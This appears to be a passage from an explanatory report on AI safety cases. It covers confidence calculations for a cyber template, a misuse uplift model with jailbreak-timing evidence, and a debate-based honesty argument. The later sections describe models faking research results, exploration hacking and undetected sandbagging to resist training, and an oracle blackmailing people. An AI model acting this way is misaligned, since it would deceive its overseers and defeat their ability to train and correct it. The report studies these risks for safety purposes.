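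These results are low partly because the inputs are low. But to reach 95% overall, each of the seven parts would need a confidence of about 99.3% under either rule. It would be hard to justify that much confidence that executives would switch off a profitable product within a day. The seven-day claim is also only a small piece of one branch, so a full safety case would need even higher confidence in each part.

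The calculation also tends to give a lower total when a developer is more thorough and replaces one vague step with several explicit ones, because each step adds some doubt. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such corrections are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

They found the numbers more useful for deciding what to work on. One defeater for the seven-day claim is that past attacks have gone undetected for weeks. Another is that a company under pressure might ignore its own shutdown procedure. On their illustrative figures, refuting the first would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the second would raise it only to 20%. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that these probabilities are better used for comparisons than as absolute measures of confidence.

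### Where the probabilities come from

A real assessment would need experts to supply the starting probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried the Delphi method, in which panel members make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. They lacked the time and access to recruit people, so they used 50 instances of a small language model, GPT-4o mini, with assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds and stopped early if the estimates were close enough together. The final figure gave more weight to instances whose answers varied less from round to round.

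They tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better *calibrated* than the site's forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. This is weak evidence that the probabilities are useful, because a forecaster who gave every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes, would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The panel also tended to avoid extreme probabilities, whereas a safety case may depend on the difference between 99% and 99.9%.

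They then asked the panel how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. The panel gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the worry that developers have incentives not to shut down a product. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a scheming model gets past fine-tuning. The estimates varied little over ten repeat runs. But fifty copies of one model probably share blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

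Barrett and colleagues expect a developer to remove or reduce most of the eight defeaters before finishing a real safety case, so they do not take these estimates at face value. If they did, the template would fail, because the chance that none of the defeaters holds would be at most 27%, and about 0.03% if the defeaters were independent.

### Evidence against the calculations

Two NASA researchers had already questioned whether such calculations work. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; shorter journal version 2017). Five of the techniques used Bayesian networks, which model how the probability of one claim depends on others. Six used theories that track uncertainty separately from belief, and one used weighted averages. They reviewed the evidence each technique's proponents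 had offered, reproduced the proponents' worked examples where possible, and varied them to see whether the answers stayed plausible.

The evidence for a technique was usually a single example with a plausible answer, and only two techniques had been assessed empirically. Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples to nine of the twelve. The other three did not necessarily pass, because the researchers had not reproduced an example for two of them.

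Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, discuss a counterexample relevant to missing claims. An argument concludes that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, with a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the side-claim from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A decision-maker who saw only the final figure would not know that the hazard list was almost certainly incomplete.

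Graydon and Holloway concluded that these techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one a positive view.

### Dealing with the defeaters first

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is to calculate probabilities last. Assessors first check the logic and the evidence, and then try to defeat the argument. They must either refute each defeater or show that its risk is negligible and accept it as a residual risk. They assign probabilities only once they believe that no credible new information would change their verdict.

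This deals with the hazard example, because no assessor would accept a claim with 0.01% confidence as true, so the argument would fail before anyone calculated anything. Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply by confidence in the side-claim, so their formula would have given 0.009% where the other technique gave 86.4%. But avoiding the known counterexamples does not show that their method leads to better decisions, and they support it with worked examples, which is the kind of evidence that Graydon and Holloway found insufficient.

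Their order also means that nobody should put a probability on the cyber template yet. Its defeaters are unresolved, so under Assurance 2.0 the claims they affect, and all the claims above those, are unsupported. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this but put a probability on it anyway to learn from the exercise. They also found that a developer might never get past this stage. If some doubt remains about whether monitoring would catch a novel attack, the developer has to show that the remaining risk is negligible, which requires estimating the harm from attacks that nobody has thought of.

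### Newer ways to combine the numbers

In the 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby stop recommending the product and the sum of doubts for general use, because both give very low answers that barely reflect the shape of the argument. They now ask why a claim has several parts, and choose the formula accordingly:

- Two independent checks may address the same worry, as when engineers both test a program and analyse its code. The doubts then multiply, so checks at 95% and 90% leave a doubt of 0.5%, or a confidence of 99.5%.
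- The parts may cover separate hazards. Confidence is then an average, weighted by how much of the risk each hazard accounts for.
- The parts may be steps in a sequence. Each step then gets a probability that assumes the earlier steps succeeded, and the assessor multiplies these.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat the seven-day claim as a sequence and get about 22% before including the final side-claim, the same figure Barrett and colleagues got by multiplying. So the new method does not raise the probability for that argument.

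The formula used to combine the probabilities can matter more than the probabilities themselves. In an example with three parts at 90%, 85% and 80%, the formulas that Bloomfield and Rushby list give results from 55% to 99.7%. Choosing between them takes judgement, and a developer who wants to release a model will be tempted to choose one that gives a high probability.

The weighted average works if each possible situation falls under exactly one hazard. It would be easy to misuse with the cyber template, which divides attacks into conventional and novel but whose top claim requires the risk from both to be acceptable. If a developer is 95% confident that the risk from conventional attacks is acceptable and 50% confident that the risk from novel ones is, its confidence that both are acceptable cannot be above 50%. Yet an average that gives conventional attacks 80% of the weight comes to 86%.

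*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) replaces the single probability with separate numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. This distinguishes a developer who has strong evidence on both sides of a claim from one who has no evidence, although both might give the claim a probability of 50%. In the paper's worked example, lowering confidence in one assumption lowers confidence in the top claim and makes that confidence less certain. Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods suit safety cases poorly, because they try to assess soundness, objections and strength all at once. Graydon and Holloway found a counterexample to an earlier technique that used the same three quantities, though this does not show that the new one fails.

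### Confidence in the argument and risk of harm

A confidence of 60% in a safety case means a 40% chance that the argument is wrong somewhere. This is not the same as a 40% chance of disaster, because a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad.

Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who has been wrong one time in twenty. If the forecaster predicts sun, we can be 95% confident in the forecast. The analogy is not ideal, because the chance of sun is also 95%. The two numbers are easier to tell apart when the claim contains a probability. For example, a developer might claim that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack is at most 0.1%, and be 95% confident in the argument for it.

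Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for combining the two:

overall risk = (confidence × risk if the argument is right) + (doubt × risk if the argument is wrong)

Suppose the risk would be 5% if the developer's argument were wrong. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.1% plus 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.35%, and most of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If the developer instead claimed a risk of one in ten million, the figure Buhl and colleagues used as an illustration, the overall risk would fall only to 0.25%. For the chance of a wrong argument to add no more than another one in ten million, that chance would have to be at most two in a million. Claiming a very low risk therefore makes little difference unless the developer is almost certain that the argument is right. The 5% is also very hard to estimate, because it applies only if the developer has misunderstood the system.

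The template's top claim contains no probability, so a percentage attached to it would express only confidence in the claim. Barrett and colleagues suggest that future work could rewrite the claim as a limit on the probability of harm above a certain number of dollars or lives. A developer might be able to support such a limit more confidently than a flat statement that the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer to put the probability inside the claim if the decision-maker wants to know the chance of harm, because the argument then has to justify that number explicitly. For the cyber template, this would require the estimates of attempts, successes and damage that Goemans and colleagues considered unattainable in 2024.

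## The misuse example: calculating the risk left after safeguards

Six months after the cyber template, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) showed how a developer could combine estimates of misuse attempts, successes and damage into a single figure for risk. Three of the six authors worked at AISI, and Joshua Clymer had led the 2024 paper that sorted safety arguments into four kinds. In the example, the developer can't make an inability argument because its own tests show that its AI assistant could give a novice meaningful help towards large-scale harm. It has to argue instead that its safeguards keep the risk low.

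The top claim is that, with safeguards in place, the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. Expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is, so a 1% chance of £100 million in damage counts as £1 million. The developer could also measure harm in deaths. To set the threshold, it would turn the risk levels in its safety framework into numbers, so that the model with safeguards is about as risky as a weaker model without them.

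The paper does not name the kind of attack, although several items of evidence mention pathogens. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an "attempt" means more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm. The safety case also needs a separate claim that the assistant could not push the risk above the threshold in any other way, such as by helping skilled groups. The only evidence offered for that claim is expert assessment of the model's test results.

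### Measuring safeguards by the time they cost

Three months earlier, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* had set out five steps for developers. First, a developer should state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. Second, it should list the safeguards, including those that control who has access and those that keep the other safeguards working over time. Third, it should gather evidence that they work, partly through outsiders. Fourth, it should plan regular reassessments. Fifth, it should decide whether all of this is enough.

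The last step is the hardest, because a developer can have many test results and still be unable to tell whether they are good enough. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, an AI Security Institute post about the misuse paper, describes the problem as choosing what to measure and where to set the threshold for a given level of risk.

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the safeguards include training the model to refuse, separate programs that screen requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, and daily updates against newly discovered jailbreaks. A red team tries to get the assistant to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. The testers are more skilled than a novice, earn large bonuses for success, and own no shares in the company. Their times should therefore underestimate how long a novice would need, which makes the estimate conservative.

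The result is a curve showing how much time an attacker loses for any number of answered requests. The developer still needs to know whether that delay is enough.

### From lost time to expected harm

The *uplift model* answers this by comparing expected harm in a world with the guarded assistant to expected harm in a world without it. It needs these inputs:

- the number of attempts per year
- the average damage per successful attempt
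- how long attackers keep trying
- the chance of success after a given time, both with no AI and with an AI that has no safeguards
- the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day
- the time lost to safeguards, from the red team's curve

For any one scenario, the formula is

expected harm per year = attempts × damage per success × average chance of success

The calculation averages the chance of success over attackers, some of whom give up early while others persist for months. The remaining risk is R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of time attackers spend.

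In the model, safeguards increase the time an attacker needs to reach a given chance of success. Suppose an attacker using an AI without safeguards would make 20 requests in 20 days and then have a 10% chance of success. If safeguards add one day per request, the same attacker needs 40 days to reach 10%. The paper writes this as p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q), where r is the number of requests, Q is the number of requests per day, and E(r) is the total time safeguards add. p_pre and p_post are the chances of success by a given time, before and after the developer adds safeguards to the AI.

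In this invented example, attackers make 10 attempts a year, work on each for 40 days on average, and do £1 million of damage each time they succeed. After t days, the chance of success is t/1000 without AI and t/200 with unguarded AI. Attackers make one harmful request a day. Because the chance of success rises linearly with time, only the average time matters, as long as nobody persists long enough for the chance to reach 100%.

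| Scenario | Chance of success after t days | Expected harm per year | Harm added by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | t/1000 | £0.4m | none |
| AI without safeguards | t/200 | £2.0m | £1.6m |
| Safeguards cost a quarter of a day per request | t/250 | £1.6m | £1.2m |
| Safeguards cost one day per request | t/400 | £1.0m | £0.6m |

With a threshold of £1 million, the developer can release the model if getting around the safeguards takes a day per request, but not if it takes a quarter of a day. The decision changes at about 0.43 of a day. If the red team measured one day because it missed an easier way around the safeguards, that mistake alone would be enough for the developer to release a model that should have failed.

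The paper's second equation, which gives the harm without AI, almost certainly contains a misprint. It uses the success curve for unguarded AI instead of the curve for no AI, which the surrounding definitions require. As printed, the equation gives a baseline of £2 million in the example, so the guarded AI would appear to prevent £1 million of harm. Because safeguards can only slow attackers down in this model, the calculated added harm could never be above zero, and every AI would pass.

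### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative":

1. Novices can succeed only by spending at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attack takes.
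5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, but spend more time getting answers.
6. Novices aim for a fixed number of answered requests per day and gain little from more.

The third assumption matters less than it seems to, because the expected harm from ten attempts is the sum of the expected harm from each, even if they tend to succeed or fail together. The estimate can be wrong if one attempt changes another's chance of success, for example because the first attacker publishes a method.

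The second and fourth are more worrying, because a useful AI might persuade more people to try. In the worked example with one day lost per request, each attempt adds £0.1 million to the expected harm with AI. If the AI raised the number of attempts from 10 to 15, expected harm would be £1.5 million, compared with a baseline of £0.4 million, and the added harm of £1.1 million would exceed the threshold. The developer can guard against this by assuming more attempts in the world with AI, but somebody has to guess how many more.

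The fifth assumption is that attackers keep using the AI even when another method would be quicker. If safeguards add more than four days to each request in the example, the formula gives attackers a lower chance of success than they would have without AI. A real attacker would use the AI for whatever it answers easily and do the rest another way. Using the average time per request could therefore overstate how strong the safeguards are, especially if they block some requests well and others badly. A more cautious model would let the attacker take the quicker route at each step.

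The sixth, the number of requests per day, needs care for a different reason. The paper advises developers to use an upper bound to be conservative. That is right when testing updates against new jailbreaks, because an attacker who asks more questions gets more answers before each update. But in the formula for the success curve, the cautious choice is a lower bound, because a higher number implies that attackers need more answers to make the same progress and so have to get past the safeguards more often. If attackers in the example made two requests a day instead of one, the estimated harm added by the AI would fall from £0.6 million to about £0.27 million. At one request every two days, it would be about £0.93 million.

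Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but warn against relying on a safety case whose conclusion depends heavily on the model's details. Making every input conservative doesn't fully solve the problem, because a calculation that always indicates danger would raise false alarms and burden companies for no reason.

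### What if the safeguards suddenly fail?

Safeguards that work at release can stop working later, for instance when someone publishes a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past them for many harmful requests. The hypothetical developer therefore commits to three policies. It will release the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, it will keep testing the safeguards after release, and it will correct a dangerous deployment within one month, if necessary by restricting access.

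To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which attackers start at random times and the safeguards fail completely at a chosen moment. Risk then rises gradually, because attackers who have already started still need time to finish. With the paper's example settings, risk took three months to exceed the threshold. The developer therefore has about two months to notice the problem, since the one-month period begins only once it has done so.

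Other settings would give a different answer. In the worked example, suppose safeguards add a day to each request until they fail, and every attempt lasts exactly 40 days and succeeds or fails on its last day. An attempt that ends s days after the safeguards fail has had 40 − s slow days and s fast ones, so its chance of success is (40 + s)/400. The annual rate of added harm then rises from £0.6 million to £1 million in 16 days. A developer that took a month to respond would be over the threshold for two weeks, even if it noticed the safeguards' failure immediately.

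The simulation makes three assumptions of its own: that after the failure, the AI behaves as if it had no safeguards; that an attacker's progress depends only on their current chance of success and the AI they have; and that the jailbreak does not change how many people try or when they start. The last assumption seems the weakest, because a widely publicised jailbreak might encourage people to try.

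The paper leaves attacks that need only a few requests or a few days as an open problem. Its argument therefore applies poorly to much of hacking, now that AI models have broken into simulated company networks in hours. A developer might not notice such an attack until the harm was done.

### How much time do real safeguards cost?

AISI has tested this input directly and reported in its Trends Report, which covers models up to October 2025, that it found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. The jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. But the effort required varied a lot. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to jailbreak another, released six months later, using a new attack. AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar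 attack.

A fortyfold increase is progress, but it may not reduce risk much, because an attacker who finds a jailbreak that keeps working has to spend the seven hours finding it only once. In the worked example, losing a day at the start would reduce the harm added by the AI only from £1.6 million to £1.55 million, because the attacker would work at full speed for the remaining 39 days. A one-off delay would have to last 12 days to reduce the harm to £1 million.

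Safeguards are much more effective if they delay an attacker repeatedly. For that, the developer has to find working jailbreaks and block them quickly, or ban the accounts that use them. The developer's speed may matter more than how hard the first jailbreak is to find, and a test that stops at the first successful jailbreak cannot measure that speed.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. Within a single system, safeguards were often much stronger against requests about biological misuse than against other harmful requests. More capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards, and the difference seemed to depend mostly on how much effort the developer had put in. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against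 the best-defended systems, which suggests that hours of expert work are not a stable measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak.

For models whose files anyone can download, safeguards may barely delay an attacker, because users can easily remove them. Developers could instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, which would lower the attacker's chance of success with unguarded AI rather than add delay. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in downloadable models of proteins, but that its effects would not necessarily survive further training by users.

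Developers now rely on this kind of reasoning for real models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company depends on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction" for people seeking dangerous help with biology or chemistry. OpenAI is less concerned about a single harmful answer because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. The uplift model follows the same logic, but the system card does not calculate expected harm from this friction.

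Its test results are also hard to use in the uplift model. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every try had the same independent chance of working, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average instead of two or three. The refusal rate doesn't show how long 12 tries would take, which could be minutes or weeks depending on the length of each try and how soon the company bans the account. A more useful test in the OpenAI system card measures how often the AI model resists as the attacker makes more attempts. Its results form a curve like the one the uplift model needs, but the curve is measured in attempts instead of hours, and the test leaves out the extra safeguards that protect the AI model in real use.

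GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. It recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is once they do. It also calls for a separate assessment of each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. A safety case based on a company's own chat service might not hold for business customers with looser restrictions.

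### A trial with 153 novices

The success curves are harder to measure, since nobody can ask novices to attempt a real attack. The closest substitute so far is a randomised controlled trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

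Half the participants could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The two groups correspond only roughly to the curves for no AI and unguarded AI, because switching off classifiers does not undo a model's training to refuse.

AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The worked example assumed that AI without safeguards multiplies the chance of success by five, so it was probably too pessimistic about the models of mid-2025. If AI multiplied the chance by 2.62, the top of that interval,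 then even a model without safeguards would add only about £0.65 million of risk in the example, and the developer could release it.

The trial also tested expert judgement, which the uplift model uses for many of its inputs. Before the results were known, subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. With 10 attempts a year and £1 million of damage per success, those forecasts imply that AI without safeguards adds £1.5 million of harm, well over the threshold. The observed rates imply that it prevents about £0.14 million of harm.

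However, only nine people completed the core tasks, so the observed rates are themselves unreliable. At the upper end of the 95% interval for the main outcome, unguarded AI would add about £1.07 million. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result shows that the experts expected the tasks to be easier than they were, but not whether the true figure is above or below a £1 million threshold.

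Hong and colleagues found clearer effects on speed. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These results fit the assumption that AI affects risk by changing how long the work takes, and they suggest that a longer trial might have found a larger difference in completion. The researchers also plotted success against time for each group, the form the uplift model requires.

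Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day. A developer should not use that figure as the rate of harmful requests, because it counts every prompt. In the worked example, 23 requests a day that each took one day would make the AI with safeguards look far worse than having no AI.

The evidence on how much novices benefit from practice with AI is mixed. In its own studies, the AI Security Institute found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier users did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Participants often could not get accurate answers about genetic sequences, and they may have lacked the knowledge to spot wrong answers.

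The researchers warn against treating their results as a worst case. Real attackers may be more practised with AI than the participants were, and the models have improved. However, the trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 48% on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, compared with 36% for a strong human expert. The trial gives reason to doubt that such scores translate directly into success for novices, but it is not evidence that Astra would help them as little as its predecessors did. A developer using the uplift model for Astra would need a new trial.

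### Labelling the inputs

In the worked example with one day lost per request, the added harm is £0.6 million and the developer can release the model. The table lists each input's label and how much that input alone would have to change to raise the added harm above £1 million.

| Input | Value | Label | Verdict reverses if the true value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year, with or without AI | 10 | Judged | 17 or more |
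| Damage per success | £1m | Judged | Above £1.67m |
| Average time invested | 40 days | Judged | Above 67 days |
| Chance of success in 40 days with unguarded AI | 20% | Judged, with some support from tests and trials | Above 28% |
| Chance of success in 40 days without AI | 4% | Judged, with some support from trials | No value is enough |
| Harmful requests per day | 1 | Judged | Below 0.43 |
| Time lost to safeguards per request | 1 day | Measured, then extrapolated | Below 0.43 of a day |

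Several of these margins are narrow, given that nobody can observe the quantities directly. Experts could easily be wrong by two-thirds about the average damage from a kind of attack that has rarely or never happened. Errors in the same direction would add up, so the verdict could reverse even if every input stayed within its own margin.

The figure for added harm is proved only in the sense that it follows from the inputs and assumptions, which may themselves be inaccurate. It also follows that risk stays below the threshold if the forecast for the next month is a true upper limit and the developer always corrects problems within that month.

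Most of the remaining claims are *judged*. Experts decide whether the red team's requests represent what attackers would ask, whether the six assumptions are cautious enough, and whether there are other routes to the same harm. They also judge whether the model behaves in tests as it will after release. Clymer and colleagues gave two reasons in 2025 for thinking that it does. The first was that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. That reason is weaker now, since OpenAI found that Astra could, when told to, underperform on tests without being detected. The second was that a model with bad aims of its own would be unlikely to want to help novices cause this kind of harm, and this reason still has some force.

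The claims about the developer's own conduct are largely *assumed*. The evidence that it will correct a dangerous deployment within a month is its own policy of doing so. The evidence that it will keep the safeguards in place is also its policies, plus a statement that no outsider seems likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. The paper suggests that developers practise their response before release. A record of these drills would at least provide a measurement of how quickly they can act.

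## The debate sketch: arguing that a capable model is honest enough

In the debate sketch of May 2025, Buhl and colleagues consider a model that might do harm of its own accord, whereas the cyber template and the misuse example deal with people who use AI to do harm. They imagine an AI company using a slightly superhuman model for AI research, including research into making later models safe. If the model has goals its developers did not intend, it could fake data or report false results, and the company might rely on them when it builds its next model. Human researchers cannot easily catch this, because the model's work is too advanced for them to check efficiently.

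The sketch is therefore an alignment argument. Its main evidence is theory about how the developer trains the model, whereas earlier sketches relied on test results. Buhl and colleagues call this kind of argument an *asymptotic guarantee*. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* defines it as a proof that if a process such as training has converged, some claim about the system must hold. The developer needs separate evidence that training did converge. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) presents this as a middle option between testing alone, which cannot cover every case in advance, and a full proof that a model obeys a specification on every input.

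The sketch uses "honest" in an unusual sense. A model is honest if its answers are correct, even if they are misleading, so an innocent mistake counts against it.

### The set-up in four steps

The developer first chooses a *low-stakes setting*, in which a small number of wrong decisions cannot cause unacceptable harm. It uses two copies of the model, called the oracle and the agent. The oracle advises researchers on what to study and how, but cannot run code. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a technical question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours with free use of the datacentre's computers. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developer resets the datacentre. Each run would replace one to two weeks of human work. The detailed argument covers only the agent; the oracle would need a separate one, because it could manipulate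 or blackmail the people it talks to.

Next, the developer trains the model by debate, with two copies of it arguing before a human or simulated judge. A person who could never find the flaw in superhuman work may still recognise it once an opponent points it out. The debaters also repeatedly narrow the dispute to one part of the argument, so the judge rules only on a small final question. Buhl and colleagues envisaged a new protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks a claim into sub-claims and the other gives each a probability. Its designers wanted to make a losing strategy of *obfuscated arguments*, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find.

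The developer also needs an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the model is not passing over strategies that would earn it much more reward. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from what it tries, so training cannot teach it to use a counterargument it never tries. A model is *exploration hacking* if it deliberately avoids good strategies to keep training from reinforcing them.

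Finally, training continues while the agent is in use. Every action prompts a debate on a question such as whether it was the right next step, and the developer retrains the model after every k steps. For a stricter check of the finished paper, a specially trained copy of the model debates it several times, and the company uses the paper only if it is judged true every time.

The safety case for this set-up has four key claims:

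1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. At such an equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. While the model is in use, its error rate stays below a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. An error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

### Has training reached an equilibrium?

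Training can find an equilibrium only if one exists that real debaters have enough computing power to play. Buhl and colleagues call for a proof that some pair of models is at equilibrium with the estimator needing only a polynomial factor more computing power than the prover, which rules out an exponential gap. The protocol was still unpublished in May 2025. Its designers have since published a theorem about it, which has its own conditions.

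The developer then has to show that training has converged. In the sketch, the evidence for this is that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind have now collected evidence of this kind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained one model to play both sides of a debate about maths problems. "Alice" solved the problem, "Bob" argued that the solution was wrong, and a weaker model judged the debate.

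To check whether the players had stopped changing, the researchers matched each one against versions of its opponent from slightly earlier and later in training. A steady win rate would not have been enough evidence, because it also stays steady when both players improve at the same pace. Bob's consistent improvement ended after about a quarter of the run and Alice's after about 40%, and there was no clear sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies.

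However, training can settle without reaching the best play. When Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on the true answers instead, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, so it was not fully using this ability in the debates. The researchers suspect that the judge was the obstacle, because Bob was slow to learn how to convince it of the truth.

To show that the point where training settled is an equilibrium of the whole game, the developer needs three more claims:

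- *Training could find the equilibrium in a realistic time.* Computers can quickly solve a related kind of game if all its strategies fit in a table. Debate strategies do not, and Buhl and colleagues call this evidence weak.
- *Exploration hacking is the main way that training could miss it.* The evidence box is empty, and Buhl and colleagues describe the claim as mostly a hunch. Training might also get stuck on a mediocre strategy for ordinary reasons.
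- *The model is not exploration hacking.* An exploration guarantee would support this, but nobody knows how to get a robust one.

Buhl and colleagues list six ideas for an exploration guarantee. In one, the developer freezes Alice and trains Bob further against it. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the debaters had not been holding back. But Bob is the same model as Alice and could still be holding back, which would also keep Alice's reward from falling much.

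Jang, Falck and colleagues ran the first experiments on the problem in *Exploration Hacking* (2026). They fine-tuned models to underperform on certain tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the hidden ability. Some of the models resisted, and their scores on those tasks stayed flat while they continued to do well on others. A developer would cite a flat training curve as evidence that training had converged, but that evidence is weak unless the developer has already ruled out exploration hacking.

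The countermeasures did well in these experiments. A second AI could pick out the resisting models from their outputs alone, and a little training on examples of good work restored the hidden ability. But the developer in the sketch may have no such examples, since nobody can reliably say what good superhuman research looks like. The researchers had also built these models to resist. When they tested leading models that hadn't been prepared this way, some reasoned about suppressing their exploration if they knew enough about their training. The main limit was their weak tendency to act on such plans, rather than an inability to make them.

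When UK AISI posted the sketch on a forum, one commenter objected that completely solving exploration hacking would be almost as hard as alignment itself. A model might know a password that no amount of trial and error would uncover. To guarantee that training would bring it out, the developer would have to make the model want to share whatever it knows, which is most of what alignment requires. This is a good objection to any claim of a worst-case guarantee, but it is weaker against the sketch's scenario, in which the model is not extremely superhuman. The same commenter thought that handling some cases at some levels of ability was very doable.

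### Does good play mean few errors?

The developer needs debate because nobody can check the model's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues compare debate to an imaginary process, M, that lays out every possible argument and counterargument and asks the judge about every branch. M could not be run in practice, but they hypothesise that its answers would be correct. A real debate follows only one branch. Good debaters choose their moves by anticipating where each branch leads, as good Go players do, so a single well-played debate is evidence of who would have won if the judge had seen every branch.

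The developer therefore has to show that debate gives the same answers as M, and that M's answers are true. The sketch calls for a proof of the first claim, whichever protocol the developer uses. The main threat to that claim is obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that M would find by searching everything but that debaters with limited computing power might never find.

Even with this proof, debate would match only a slightly altered version of M, because training never reaches an exact equilibrium. The sketch therefore also needs *stability*, which means that small changes in the probabilities given to sub-claims do not change the final answer. Suppose a conclusion depends on a sub-claim being more likely than not, and M would give that sub-claim a probability of 51%. Underestimating it by two percentage points would reverse the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to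 show that real research questions are stable, so they left this evidence box empty too. The danger from this gap may be limited, because prover-estimator debate should return no answer to an unstable question, but the system would not be very useful if many research questions are unstable.

Whether M's answers are true depends partly on whether step-by-step argument leads to the truth, and the sketch offers only theoretical reasons to think it does. Some of what good researchers know is taste built up from many examples, which they may be unable to defend in steps. A more worrying defeater is that a debater could use a word in different senses in different sub-claims, and a judge who sees only one sub-claim would miss the trick. An older protocol, cross-examination, prevents this, but prover-estimator debate does not.

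The argument also depends on the judges. Their random mistakes should average out during training, but the model can learn to exploit systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case, and propose trial debates as evidence of its quality. When they wrote, debate had helped mainly in experiments where the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge.

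In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage. Non-experts chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It did not improve when a single AI argued for one of the statements. This supports debate, but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

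Training takes far more judgements than people can supply, so the sketch uses an AI that simulates human judges. Buhl and colleagues would need evidence that this AI simulates them accurately and is not itself scheming. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant. But these judges gave their own verdicts, and a model trained to imitate people might respond differently.

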